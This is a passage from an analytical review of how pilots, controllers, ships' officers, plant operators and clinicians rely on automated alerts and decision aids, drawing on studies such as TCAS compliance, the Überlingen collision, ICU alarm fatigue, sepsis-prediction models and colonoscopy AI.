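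The compliance rate for "level off" may also overstate the system's influence on pilots. Airbus explains that the warning logic predicts collisions from an aircraft's current trajectory. If the aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below other traffic, the system may therefore tell the pilot to level off when she was already about to do so. She would then count as complying even if the command had not influenced her. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often delay their response until they reach the level the controller assigned.

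Commands to climb or descend are a better test because they usually require pilots to change their plans. By the second method, 63 of the 270 crews who received one showed no response after eight seconds. For 22 of them, the command ended within the next four seconds. Of the other 41, 36 still had not responded after twelve seconds, four had moved the wrong way and one had begun to comply, but weakly. Slow reactions can't easily explain this, so some of these pilots probably decided not to comply or didn't understand that they had to.

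Crews in level flight complied least. Of the 38 who received a climb or descend command, two followed it fully and 24 did not respond. These numbers are small, and some responses may look later or weaker than they were because the radar system updates only every four seconds and smooths the aircraft's movement. But pilots may find it harder to accept a command to leave a steady, authorised altitude than one to climb a little faster.

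### Why a pilot might not follow

The radar study did not investigate pilots' reasons. In the pilot survey, the most common reason for not following a command was that the crew could see the other aircraft (45% of cases). US rules allow a crew to decline a command if they have definitely seen the aircraft that triggered it and can ensure safe separation. But a pilot can misidentify the aircraft or misjudge how its path will cross hers. Seeing the other aircraft also seems unlikely to explain all of the radar results, because compliance was no better at high altitude, where closing speeds make other aircraft harder to spot.

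Some pilots misunderstand commands from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes a near-collision in which the crew of a climbing Airbus A319 heard "adjust vertical speed" and climbed much faster, when the command meant they should reduce their vertical speed. A later version of TCAS replaced it with "level off", which states the required action. The A319 crew trusted the system enough to act on it at once, so more trust would not have helped them.

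The danger of non-compliance is harder to measure. Among close encounters with a descend command, the strict method gives an average vertical distance of 407 feet when crews followed the command, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they went the wrong way. These averages rest on four, twelve and two cases respectively. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that it could not directly determine from the study whether non-compliance had made flights less safe. An earlier EUROCONTROL review of 90 incidents in which aircraft came too close is more worrying. Two of the seven most serious involved a crew that did not follow a command, and only luck prevented a collision.

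A few crews could not have complied because they would never have received a command. In two weeks of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that the system was set to give only traffic alerts on 0.6% of flights and was not working on 1.4%. They think most crews in the first group had selected the wrong mode by mistake. The display still shows surrounding traffic in that mode, so the crew may not notice the error.

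### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people, many of them Russian schoolchildren, and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and was working two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had limited his conflict-warning system and disrupted the telephones.

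The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they continued down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

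Each crew relied on a source that usually gave good instructions. The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and followed the controller, who appeared to have a view of both aircraft. But he could not see the TCAS commands on his screen and did not know that he was sending the Tupolev the same way as the Boeing. German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS command. They also criticised the rules for using TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory.

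Coordinated TCAS commands protect both aircraft only if each crew can count on the other to comply. A pilot who overrides a command because she thinks another manoeuvre is better may steer into the path of a pilot who obeyed. International rules therefore now require crews to follow a TCAS command even when it contradicts a controller. Such a rule can matter more than how much an individual pilot trusts the system, because it makes her behaviour predictable to the other crew when there is no time to talk.

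### New logic and automatic manoeuvres

TCAS chooses commands using rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, a newer family of systems, engineers instead model how aircraft are likely to move and how pilots may respond, and assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of command. A computer then calculates in advance which command has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in tables. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and looks up the command.

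TCAS and ACAS X do not learn in service, so they don't adapt to pilots who ignore commands or to a particular crew or airline. Their behaviour changes only when engineers issue an approved new version, so experience with either system remains a fair guide to its future performance as long as the version and the kind of traffic stay the same. But a pilot who receives one command in ten years has little experience to go on, so her trust must rest mostly on training and on what colleagues and instructors tell her.

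The new logic is designed to prevent collisions while avoiding unnecessary alerts, which could give pilots more reason to comply. It can also allow for pilots who respond late or weakly, if the model of their behaviour is realistic. But pilots can still decline a command as long as it is up to them to carry it out.

Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of commands in busy airspace by slowing the climb or descent earlier when an aircraft nears its assigned level with traffic close by. Another helps crews follow the remaining commands by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre or showing the pilot how to fly it by hand. Automatic execution removes the reaction delay and the risk of climbing too weakly. Under-reliance would then mean disconnecting the autopilot during the manoeuvre rather than failing to start it. If the autopilot is off when the command comes, the pilot still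 has to fly a manoeuvre she rarely practises.

### Controllers who receive their own solutions

Air traffic controllers often have minutes, not seconds, to separate two aircraft, and there are usually several safe ways to do it, such as turning either aircraft or changing its altitude or speed. A controller may therefore reject a safe recommendation because she would have solved the problem differently.

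Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this idea, which they call strategic conformance, in experiments with working controllers. The controllers first resolved conflicts in a simulator. Later they saw disguised versions of the same conflicts, with recommendations that seemed to come from a machine. Some recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and others showed a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and agreed with them more strongly, but still rejected some of them.

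A preference for one's own method therefore explains only part of the resistance to automated advice. A controller may also be inconsistent, turning an aircraft left one day and right another in the same situation. She may want to work out the problem herself, or be wary of advice that she thinks came from a machine. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

A system that imitates each controller might win acceptance quickly, but it would also imitate her weaknesses. If she tends to notice conflicts late or choose inefficient turns, she may readily accept advice with the same faults. Imitation may be most useful when a system is new and controllers are still deciding whether to use it.

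Working controllers are warier of some kinds of output than others. In the earlier study of conflict alerts, controllers who received more false alerts did not ignore more true ones. A recommended solution gives a controller more to disagree with, because accepting it means adopting a plan, while responding to an alert means looking at traffic she is already watching.

### On the bridge of a ship

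Ships' officers usually have more time than pilots to compare an automated output with other evidence, but they may not use that time, as the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 shows. Within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda for Boston, its satellite receiver lost the signal because an antenna cable had come loose. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind or current. A brief alarm sounded and small letters appeared on the receiver's display, but the autopilot kept using the positions as if they were accurate.

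The officers regularly plotted these positions on a chart. The plots looked right because the autopilot was using the same false data to steer the ship along the planned route. An independent radio-navigation receiver could have revealed the error, but the officers did not compare its positions with the ones they plotted. As they neared the coast, the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy he expected. The second officer did not see the next buoy but reported that the ship had passed it. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles off course.

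The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, poor training by the cruise line, and deficiencies in the design of the system and the procedures for using it. The officers had followed a checking routine, but much of it compared the automation's output with other output from the same system. Their professional habits offered little protection because years of accurate positions had led them to expect accuracy, and they interpreted doubtful evidence to fit that expectation.

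Maritime companies are developing assistants that recommend how to avoid collisions. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people connected with the Antwerp Maritime Academy, including its students and former students. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift. Half of the 62 who reported their experience had spent more than six years at sea.

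Participants saw still images of a simple encounter between ships and then of a more crowded one, and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with a recommendation, which was always correct, and scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

Their attitudes were favourable but cautious. On a five-point version of the Jian questionnaire, they typically disagreed mildly with statements that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, and were neutral on statements that it was dependable or trustworthy. Trust did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. It also did not differ significantly by age or experience, but 66 people in five groups are too few to rule out such differences.

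Most participants said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. Their own answers generally already matched the correct interpretation, so they may not have been resisting its advice. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how officers respond when the assistant disagrees with them, and none about what they do when it is wrong.

Participants' written comments are more informative. They thought the assistant could save time and give young officers confidence, but worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. They also mentioned faulty sensors, jamming and false satellite signals. These concerns closely resemble what happened on the *Royal Majesty*. However, officers who name over-reliance as a danger in a survey may be just as prone to it during a night watch.

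### In the control room

Control-room staff must often deal with many outputs at once. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied this with 47 students in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had alarms and on-screen procedures. The other also had an AI system that identified the probable fault, showed the relevant step of the procedure and suggested a control setting.

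The AI system used two models. The first, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, found the fault and calculated a safe range for the control. The second, trained by trial and error in the simulator, chose an exact value. If that value fell outside the safe range, the display showed only the range. The student had to acknowledge the suggestion and then make the change by hand.

Students faced three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, a pressure controller failed and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow into a tank. In the last, a cooling problem set off a flood of alarms. The researchers recorded the students' actions, eye movements, pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature, and asked them about workload, awareness and trust.

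Students with the AI reacted faster, dealt with fewer alarms and reported less workload, but they scored lower on situation awareness. During critical alarms they looked more at the AI's suggestion and less at the written procedure. Despite the faster reactions, the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups.

The paper's reporting makes firmer conclusions difficult. Its abstract says awareness increased, but its results show a decrease. The results section reports better overall performance for the group without AI, while the discussion reports it for the group with AI. The paper also gives no tests of statistical significance for these comparisons. The drop in awareness is plausible, but licensed nuclear operators in full-scope simulators showed no such drop as automation increased, perhaps because they already knew the plant well.

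The bodily measures were also hard to interpret. Among students who had the AI, those who trusted it more reacted faster and had a lower pulse and skin conductance, which Abbas and colleagues took as a sign of less stress. Yet the group with the AI had higher skin conductance and a lower pulse than the group without it. If both signals measured only stress, they should have risen or fallen together. Students also rated their trust only at the end, so those who had coped well may have credited the AI for it.

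Students who kept closer to the suggested values performed better, as one would expect, since the researchers treated the suggestions as the best possible actions. The experiment does not show whether students would have noticed a bad suggestion. During the flood of alarms, even students with the AI found it hard to follow its values precisely and recover the plant.

Plants would struggle to collect such measurements every day, and *Managing the unexpected* (2025) notes that operators may find eye trackers and brain-recording caps intrusive. It examines, again in a simulated formaldehyde plant, whether a control system's existing records can help predict how an operator will respond to an alarm. Abbas and colleagues tried something similar and report 95.8% accuracy in predicting failure during the flood of alarms. With so few students, that figure needs testing on new people, preferably working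 operators. Even an accurate prediction of failure would not show whether the operator had trusted the system too much or too little, or had run out of time.

Power grids and railways add another difficulty, because a problem such as restoring power after a storm may have no single correct answer. After a train breaks down, a railway dispatcher may hold one service to protect another. She may reject the software's plan because she knows about a repair crew or a crowded platform missing from its data. A researcher would have to compare the outcomes of both plans before calling this under-reliance. In this respect the dispatcher is more like the air traffic controllers than like the students, for whom the researchers had decided the right action in advance.

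### What training, procedures and accountability change

Training helps operators recognise a situation, but it may not cover the output that matters. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots train for commands that take them through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots who had failed to follow a command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The rest presumably had some, so recent training does not guarantee compliance. To judge whether it helps, one would also need to know how many compliant pilots had recently trained. EUROCONTROL recommends realistic simulator sessions in which pilots do not know that a command is coming, which should at least test how they respond to the surprise they would face in flight.

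Airline pilots complied better in the radar study than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft. Stricter training and monitoring could explain this, but the groups may also fly in different traffic and receive different commands. The study found no notable difference in compliance between aircraft types, or between aircraft registered in Europe and elsewhere.

Depending on the job, procedures can require operators to follow automated advice immediately or to check it first. A pilot should follow a collision-avoidance command at once, because she has seconds to act and another crew may depend on her. A ship's officer has time to compare the satellite position with an independent source, and should do so because an unnoticed error can grow for hours. A rule requiring officers to trust the navigation system without checking it would have been disastrous on the *Royal Majesty*, while a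 pilot who confirmed every command first would often act too late.

Accountability also differs. An airline can compare a pilot's response with the recorded command and discuss it with her afterwards, and a pilot who obeys a wrong command has followed the rules. A ship's master who accepts bad advice from an assistant remains responsible for the collision, so he has good reason to keep using his own judgement even when the assistant is usually right, a pressure that the students in the simulated plant did not face.

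## How do clinicians and patients respond to systems that monitor and treat?

Much of the research on trust in medical AI concerns images that a clinician reads at a desk, such as X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can look again, and the scan will not have changed. Her decisions are therefore a weaker guide to those of a nurse whose patient is getting worse, or of someone whose pump is about to give her insulin. Systems that monitor and treat differ in how directly they act on the body. A bedside monitor only reports on it, a sepsis alert calls for treatment, a colonoscopy aid guides a doctor whose instrument is already inside the patient, and an insulin pump gives the drug itself.

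### Alarms at the bedside

An intensive-care monitor tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects a dangerous rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Monitors at the 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most only put a message on the screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

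Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient produced 45.2% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes, to 97% for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm.

A correct alarm may still require no treatment. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, and guidelines do not recommend drug treatment for shorter ones. Those 12 episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites earlier observational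 studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms required no action.

When emergencies are rare, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms, but settings and software added to the problem in San Francisco. The patient with the most checked alarms had weak heart signals in six of the seven available recordings. The seventh was strong enough, but the software did not make full use of it. Another patient, whose heartbeat was persistently irregular and averaged just above the alarm limit, set off 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. A nurse could have raised the limit and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message. Nurses had also switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Without that setting, the software can mistake paced beats for an abnormal rhythm.

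Alarm fatigue is the desensitisation that such a volume of alarms can cause. It became a public concern in the United States in 2010, after a hospital patient died of cardiac arrest. The monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Drew and colleagues showed how many alarms nurses face, but not how nurses respond to them.

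Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured staff responses at three Swedish hospitals, where monitors raised 396,011 alarms in two months. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with responses about 21 seconds slower for less severe alarms, but less than one second slower for the most severe.

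In interviews, however, the staff described alarm fatigue. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf", because so many had meant nothing. Some colleagues thought the fatigue slowed their responses, while others believed they still reacted quickly to severe alarms. The median response times fit the second view better. Staff seem to save their attention for the alarms that matter most, which is a sensible way to cope with too many.

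These response times are only partly reassuring. Staff took more than 33 seconds to confirm a quarter of severe alarms, and the longest delays are the most likely to harm a patient. Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button at the bedside, which a nurse can do without examining the patient. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true, so they could not check whether staff had missed any real emergencies.

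### Fewer alarms, but not much more trust

Hospitals can cut alarms quite easily. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*) changed 17 monitor settings in a 20-bed intensive care unit and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell by 33%, from about 88 to 59 per patient per day. The reported reduction is 24% because it compares raw totals and doesn't adjust for the second period having more patient days.

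More than nine-tenths of the fall in alarms came from types the team had switched off, mostly those for extra heartbeats. Blood-pressure alarms fell by only about a tenth, and oxygen alarms rose slightly. The nurses' attitudes hardly changed. Of the 24 who completed both surveys, no more than six changed their view on any statement, and half still wanted more training. If the remaining alarms are false as often as before, a nurse has fewer interruptions but no more reason to believe the next alarm.

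Adjusting alarm limits for each patient should make the remaining alarms more informative. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tested a program that prompts nurses to consider new limits after they repeatedly silence the same alarm. The alarms it targeted fell by 4.7%. Heart-rate, breathing and arterial-pressure alarms became less frequent, but oxygen alarms and the most urgent alarms did not fall significantly. Fewer nurses reported seeing someone ignore an important alarm. The unit had already removed some of its worst nuisance alarms, which may have limited the gain. The study had no comparison unit, and some of its authors worked for the monitor's manufacturer.

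Other efforts have tried to change how nurses respond to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes an Iranian hospital where researchers observed 60 intensive-care nurses for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a four-hour workshop. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half were still ineffective, even with an observer in the room. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports response times 15% to 23% shorter among nurses who received a simple reminder. It also cites a study by Lewis and Oster in which alarms fell by 31% after a unit adopted a set of measures that included changing electrodes, adjusting alarm limits and educating staff.

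A meta-analysis by Gul, Intepeler and Bektas found no significant overall effect of such measures on nurses' alarm fatigue, but it pooled only seven studies, too few to rule out a useful effect. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 more recent publications and could not establish which approach works best or whether the improvements last. Hospitals therefore have good evidence that they can make monitors quieter, but much less evidence that nurses then respond better to the remaining alarms.

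### Alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics can save the patient, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. Hospitals therefore use software that searches patients' records for warning patterns and alerts staff. Unlike most bedside alarms, the alert is a prompt for a clinician to consider a diagnosis and start treatment.

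University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted from Epic, a maker of electronic health records (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the flagged stays, and the model missed 67% of all sepsis cases. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic has since revised the model.

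A clinician who ignored most of these alerts would usually have been right. A nurse would also have had little basis for treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear, since 5.4% of stays without an alert involved sepsis, compared with about 6.6% of all stays.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this mistake "AI omission trust". They suggest that a low sepsis score may lead staff to recheck a patient's vital signs less often. If the patient then deteriorates, the records will show a missed diagnosis but no sign that the software influenced the clinician. They present no data, and the idea is less new than they suggest, since human-factors researchers have long studied reliance on the absence of alerts. But their point about records is useful. A hospital can count the alerts clinicians dismissed far more easily than the checks they skipped because there was no alert.

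The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, was better received. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis. The system identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians thus evaluated most alerts and rejected more than half of those, as one would hope when alerts are often wrong, but the figures don't show whether they rejected the right ones.

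In a companion paper, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis who triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that sells the technology.

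Prompt confirmation may not have caused the difference. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones rather than care with and without the system. A patient with a high fever and an obvious infection is easier to diagnose, and perhaps easier to treat, than one whose sepsis looks like heart failure. Quick confirmation may also reflect a well-staffed ward or an attentive doctor, either of which could help the patient even without an alert. The researchers adjusted for the severity of illness in the records, but records cannot capture all of these differences. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients most likely to die, the study could instead understate the benefit of prompt confirmation.

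Escobar and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in a study of a system that predicts deterioration in general, not just sepsis. They compared patients whose risk score crossed the alert threshold in hospitals where the system was running with similar patients in hospitals where it had not yet started. The comparison did not depend on how anyone responded to the alert. Across 19 hospitals in California, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system in use. However, specially trained nurses screened the alerts remotely before contacting the ward, so they may have contributed as much to the benefit as the software did.

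Arabi and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia began using a sepsis alert. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell by 15%. The alert used a simple score based on signs such as blood pressure and breathing rate, not machine learning. The Michigan results show that staff can learn very little from a sophisticated model, but a simple alert can evidently help if they have a clear way to respond to it.

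### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI aid analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything suspicious. The doctor has to decide within seconds whether to stop, because the camera keeps moving. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials by Hassan and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44% of patients with an AI aid and 36% without one.

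In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors who regularly use AI have to work without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI for a trial in late 2021, after which the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

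| Examinations | Number | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Their explanation is that doctors who regularly use AI become less attentive and motivated when they have to search without it.

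The last row of the table suggests that something else may have changed too. If nothing else had changed and the AI helped as much as in the randomised trials, detection with AI should have risen above 28.4%, but it was lower. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, since the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and hurried or tired doctors probably find fewer adenomas. The study did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI, so it cannot separate these explanations from a loss of skill.

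Three months is also a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the ability to recognise an adenoma but fallen into the habit of waiting for a box to appear. That habit might fade after a few weeks without the aid, while a real loss of skill would probably need retraining. Researchers could test this by switching the AI off for longer and seeing whether detection recovers. Either way, the study gives hospitals a good reason to monitor how well their doctors perform without the aid. Monitoring may be even more important for trainees, because a doctor who has always used the aid may never learn to search well alone.

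### Machines that give the treatment

Some machines treat the patient directly while a clinician supervises. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that seriously injured patients in the 1980s, as a case of overreliance on automation. Leveson and Turner (1993) describe how software errors led the machine to give six patients massive overdoses. In one case in Texas, it stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to clearing frequent minor faults with one key, so she pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

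The operator relied on the machine too much, but she had also learned to dismiss its error messages. Frequent false or trivial warnings can therefore cause over-reliance as well as under-reliance, because operators who learn to ignore them are trusting the machine to carry on.

With automated insulin delivery, the operator is the patient. She wears the pump all day, sees its mistakes in her own glucose readings and can switch the automation off at any time. The first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, adjusted background insulin automatically but needed frequent finger-prick tests to calibrate its sensor. It also returned to manual mode when it could not control glucose or when its sensor readings were unreliable.

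Many patients stopped using the system's automatic mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 users at a US clinic, and 33% had stopped within a year. Sensor trouble was the most common reason, accounting for 62% of those who stopped. Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020) found that 28 of 92 children and young adults (30%) had stopped within six months. They complained most about calibration, the number of alarms and the time it took to keep the system working. Those with worse glucose control at the start, who had the most to gain from the system, were more likely to stop.

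Some of these users may have believed that the pump calculated doses well and still decided that better glucose readings were not worth being woken by an alarm every night. Others doubted the doses themselves, since disappointing glucose control was also among the complaints. The two groups need different remedies, but a log that records only when the automatic mode was off does not show which group a user belongs to.

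Users can also override a pump without switching it off. Some enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten so that it will give more insulin. Users of the 670G had a reason to do this because they could not lower its fixed glucose target. The log then shows that the user accepted every dose, although she entered false data to get the dose she wanted. She may have information that the algorithm lacks, for example that she is getting ill and needs more insulin. But if she is wrong, she will get too much insulin, and the pump will calculate its next doses as if she had eaten.

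Users seem less likely to give up newer devices. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) studied 9,451 people who used Tandem's Control-IQ system, whose sensor needs no routine finger-prick calibration. Over a year, the typical user kept the automation on 94% of the time, and the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 64% to 74%. But the study included only people with a full year of data, which excluded anyone who gave up early. The 94% figure is therefore not comparable with the 670G results, which include people who stopped.

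A randomised trial by Bergenstal and colleagues (2021) gives a fairer comparison because the same 113 people, aged 14 to 29, used both the 670G and a newer Medtronic system, each for 12 weeks and in random order. They kept the automatic mode on about 75% of the time with the 670G and 86% with the newer system, so they used the automation more when its design improved. Their glucose was in the target range 63% of the time with the 670G and 67% with the newer system. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether they would have kept using the automatic mode, since most of the young people who abandoned the 670G did so after the third month.

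A better pump may also encourage a new kind of over-reliance. Newer systems can correct some of the rise in glucose when a user forgets to enter a meal. This protects her, but it also makes forgetting less harmful, so she may come to rely on a correction that arrives too late to prevent the rise. Measuring time in automatic mode would not detect this reliance, because her record would look like perfect use.

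### What clinicians say they need

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and grouped the influences on trust into eight themes.

| Theme | What raises trust | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| System transparency | Earlier use; validation in randomised trials | Opaque algorithms; unclear recommendations |
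| Training and familiarity | Training and experience with the system | Too little training |
| System usability | Seeing how the system behaves; colleagues' endorsement | Disrupted work; threats to professional autonomy |
| Clinical reliability | Fit with clinical judgement; less work | Doubts about accuracy |
| Credibility and validation | Sound development methods | Little testing in other settings |
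| Ethical considerations | Credible developers; involvement of those affected | Liability; fear of clinical errors |
| Human-centric design | Recommendations that people can interpret | Impersonal care; harm to the relationship with patients |
| Customisation and control | Being able to adjust the system and ask questions | Bias; fear of losing jobs |

The themes overlap, and the review does not rank them. It covers what clinicians say about their trust more than what they do. Tun and colleagues list interviews as the method in 19 of the 27 studies, though elsewhere they describe some of these as quantitative surveys. None of the methods they list records whether clinicians followed a system's advice.

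What clinicians said about TREWS roughly agrees with what they did. In interviews for one of the 27 studies, 13 physicians and seven nurses said that their trust in the system depended on their own experience with it, their colleagues' recommendations, understanding how its makers had developed and tested it, and being able to adjust it. In the hospitals' records, clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to a new one. That fits what they said about experience, although clinicians inclined to respond to alerts will also have gained more experience with them.

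Clinicians say they want systems they can adapt. The Swedish emergency staff wanted alarm limits to suit each patient but said they rarely changed them, and the San Francisco nurses left many monitors on unsuitable settings. Clinicians may want the option but lack the time to use it. If so, adding more settings would meet their request without changing what they do at the bedside.

Requests for training and transparency need the same caution. Half of the nurses in the unit that Sowan and colleagues studied asked for more training after receiving some. The training may have been too short, or the monitors may have been too hard to use. Clinicians often object to opaque algorithms, but the young people who stopped using the 670G complained mostly about alarms and effort, which an explanation of how the pump calculates its doses would not have reduced.

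The review by Wong and colleagues covers thirty years of work on trust in automation and AI, with a focus on health care. It groups the influences on trust into the user, the system and the context, and describes failures from both too little and too much trust. Clinicians override many medication warnings because the warnings are frequent and unspecific, while radiologists can read scans less well when they rely too heavily on software that marks suspicious areas. The review is narrative and has no pooled figures, so it doesn't establish which failure is more common.

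Like Strong and colleagues, Wong and colleagues want researchers to report a system's performance alongside people's responses to it. In the alarm studies, Drew and colleagues determined which of the alarms they checked were false, while Johansson and colleagues measured how quickly staff responded. Neither study has both kinds of data, so neither can show whether the alarms that staff ignored were false.

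## What helps operators accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones?

A method improves reliance only if it widens the gap between how often operators accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Designers have tried showing a system's confidence or what it is doing, explaining its outputs, making operators think before they see an answer, and letting them practise with failures. A few researchers have built systems that estimate the operator's trust and adjust to it.

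### Showing how sure the system is

If grid software raises the same alarm for a dead line and for a doubtful meter reading, the operator has to treat all its alarms alike. In the earlier example, the software raised 5,090 alarms in 100,000 checks, and only 95 of them were real. Suppose it could sort them into two grades:

| Grade | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
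| Urgent | 70 | 200 | 26% |
| Possible | 25 | 4,795 | 0.5% |

If missing a fault is 20 times as bad as acting needlessly, she should act on any alarm with more than a 4.8% chance of being real. With a single grade of alarm, she would ignore them all and miss all 100 faults, which is as bad as 2,000 needless actions. With two grades, the software detects no more faults, but she would act on the urgent alarms only. She would miss 30 faults, including the five that the software never detects, and act needlessly 200 times, which together is as bad as 800 needless actions.

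In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that advised on ice building up on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence updated throughout the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

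This is some of the best evidence for any of these methods, because the participants were trained, had to fly an aircraft at the same time, and could fail in a way that mattered. The comparison also shows why a general figure is of limited use, since a pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still can't tell which advice to doubt. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar result from 1994 in its history of the field. Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, which improved their estimates of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

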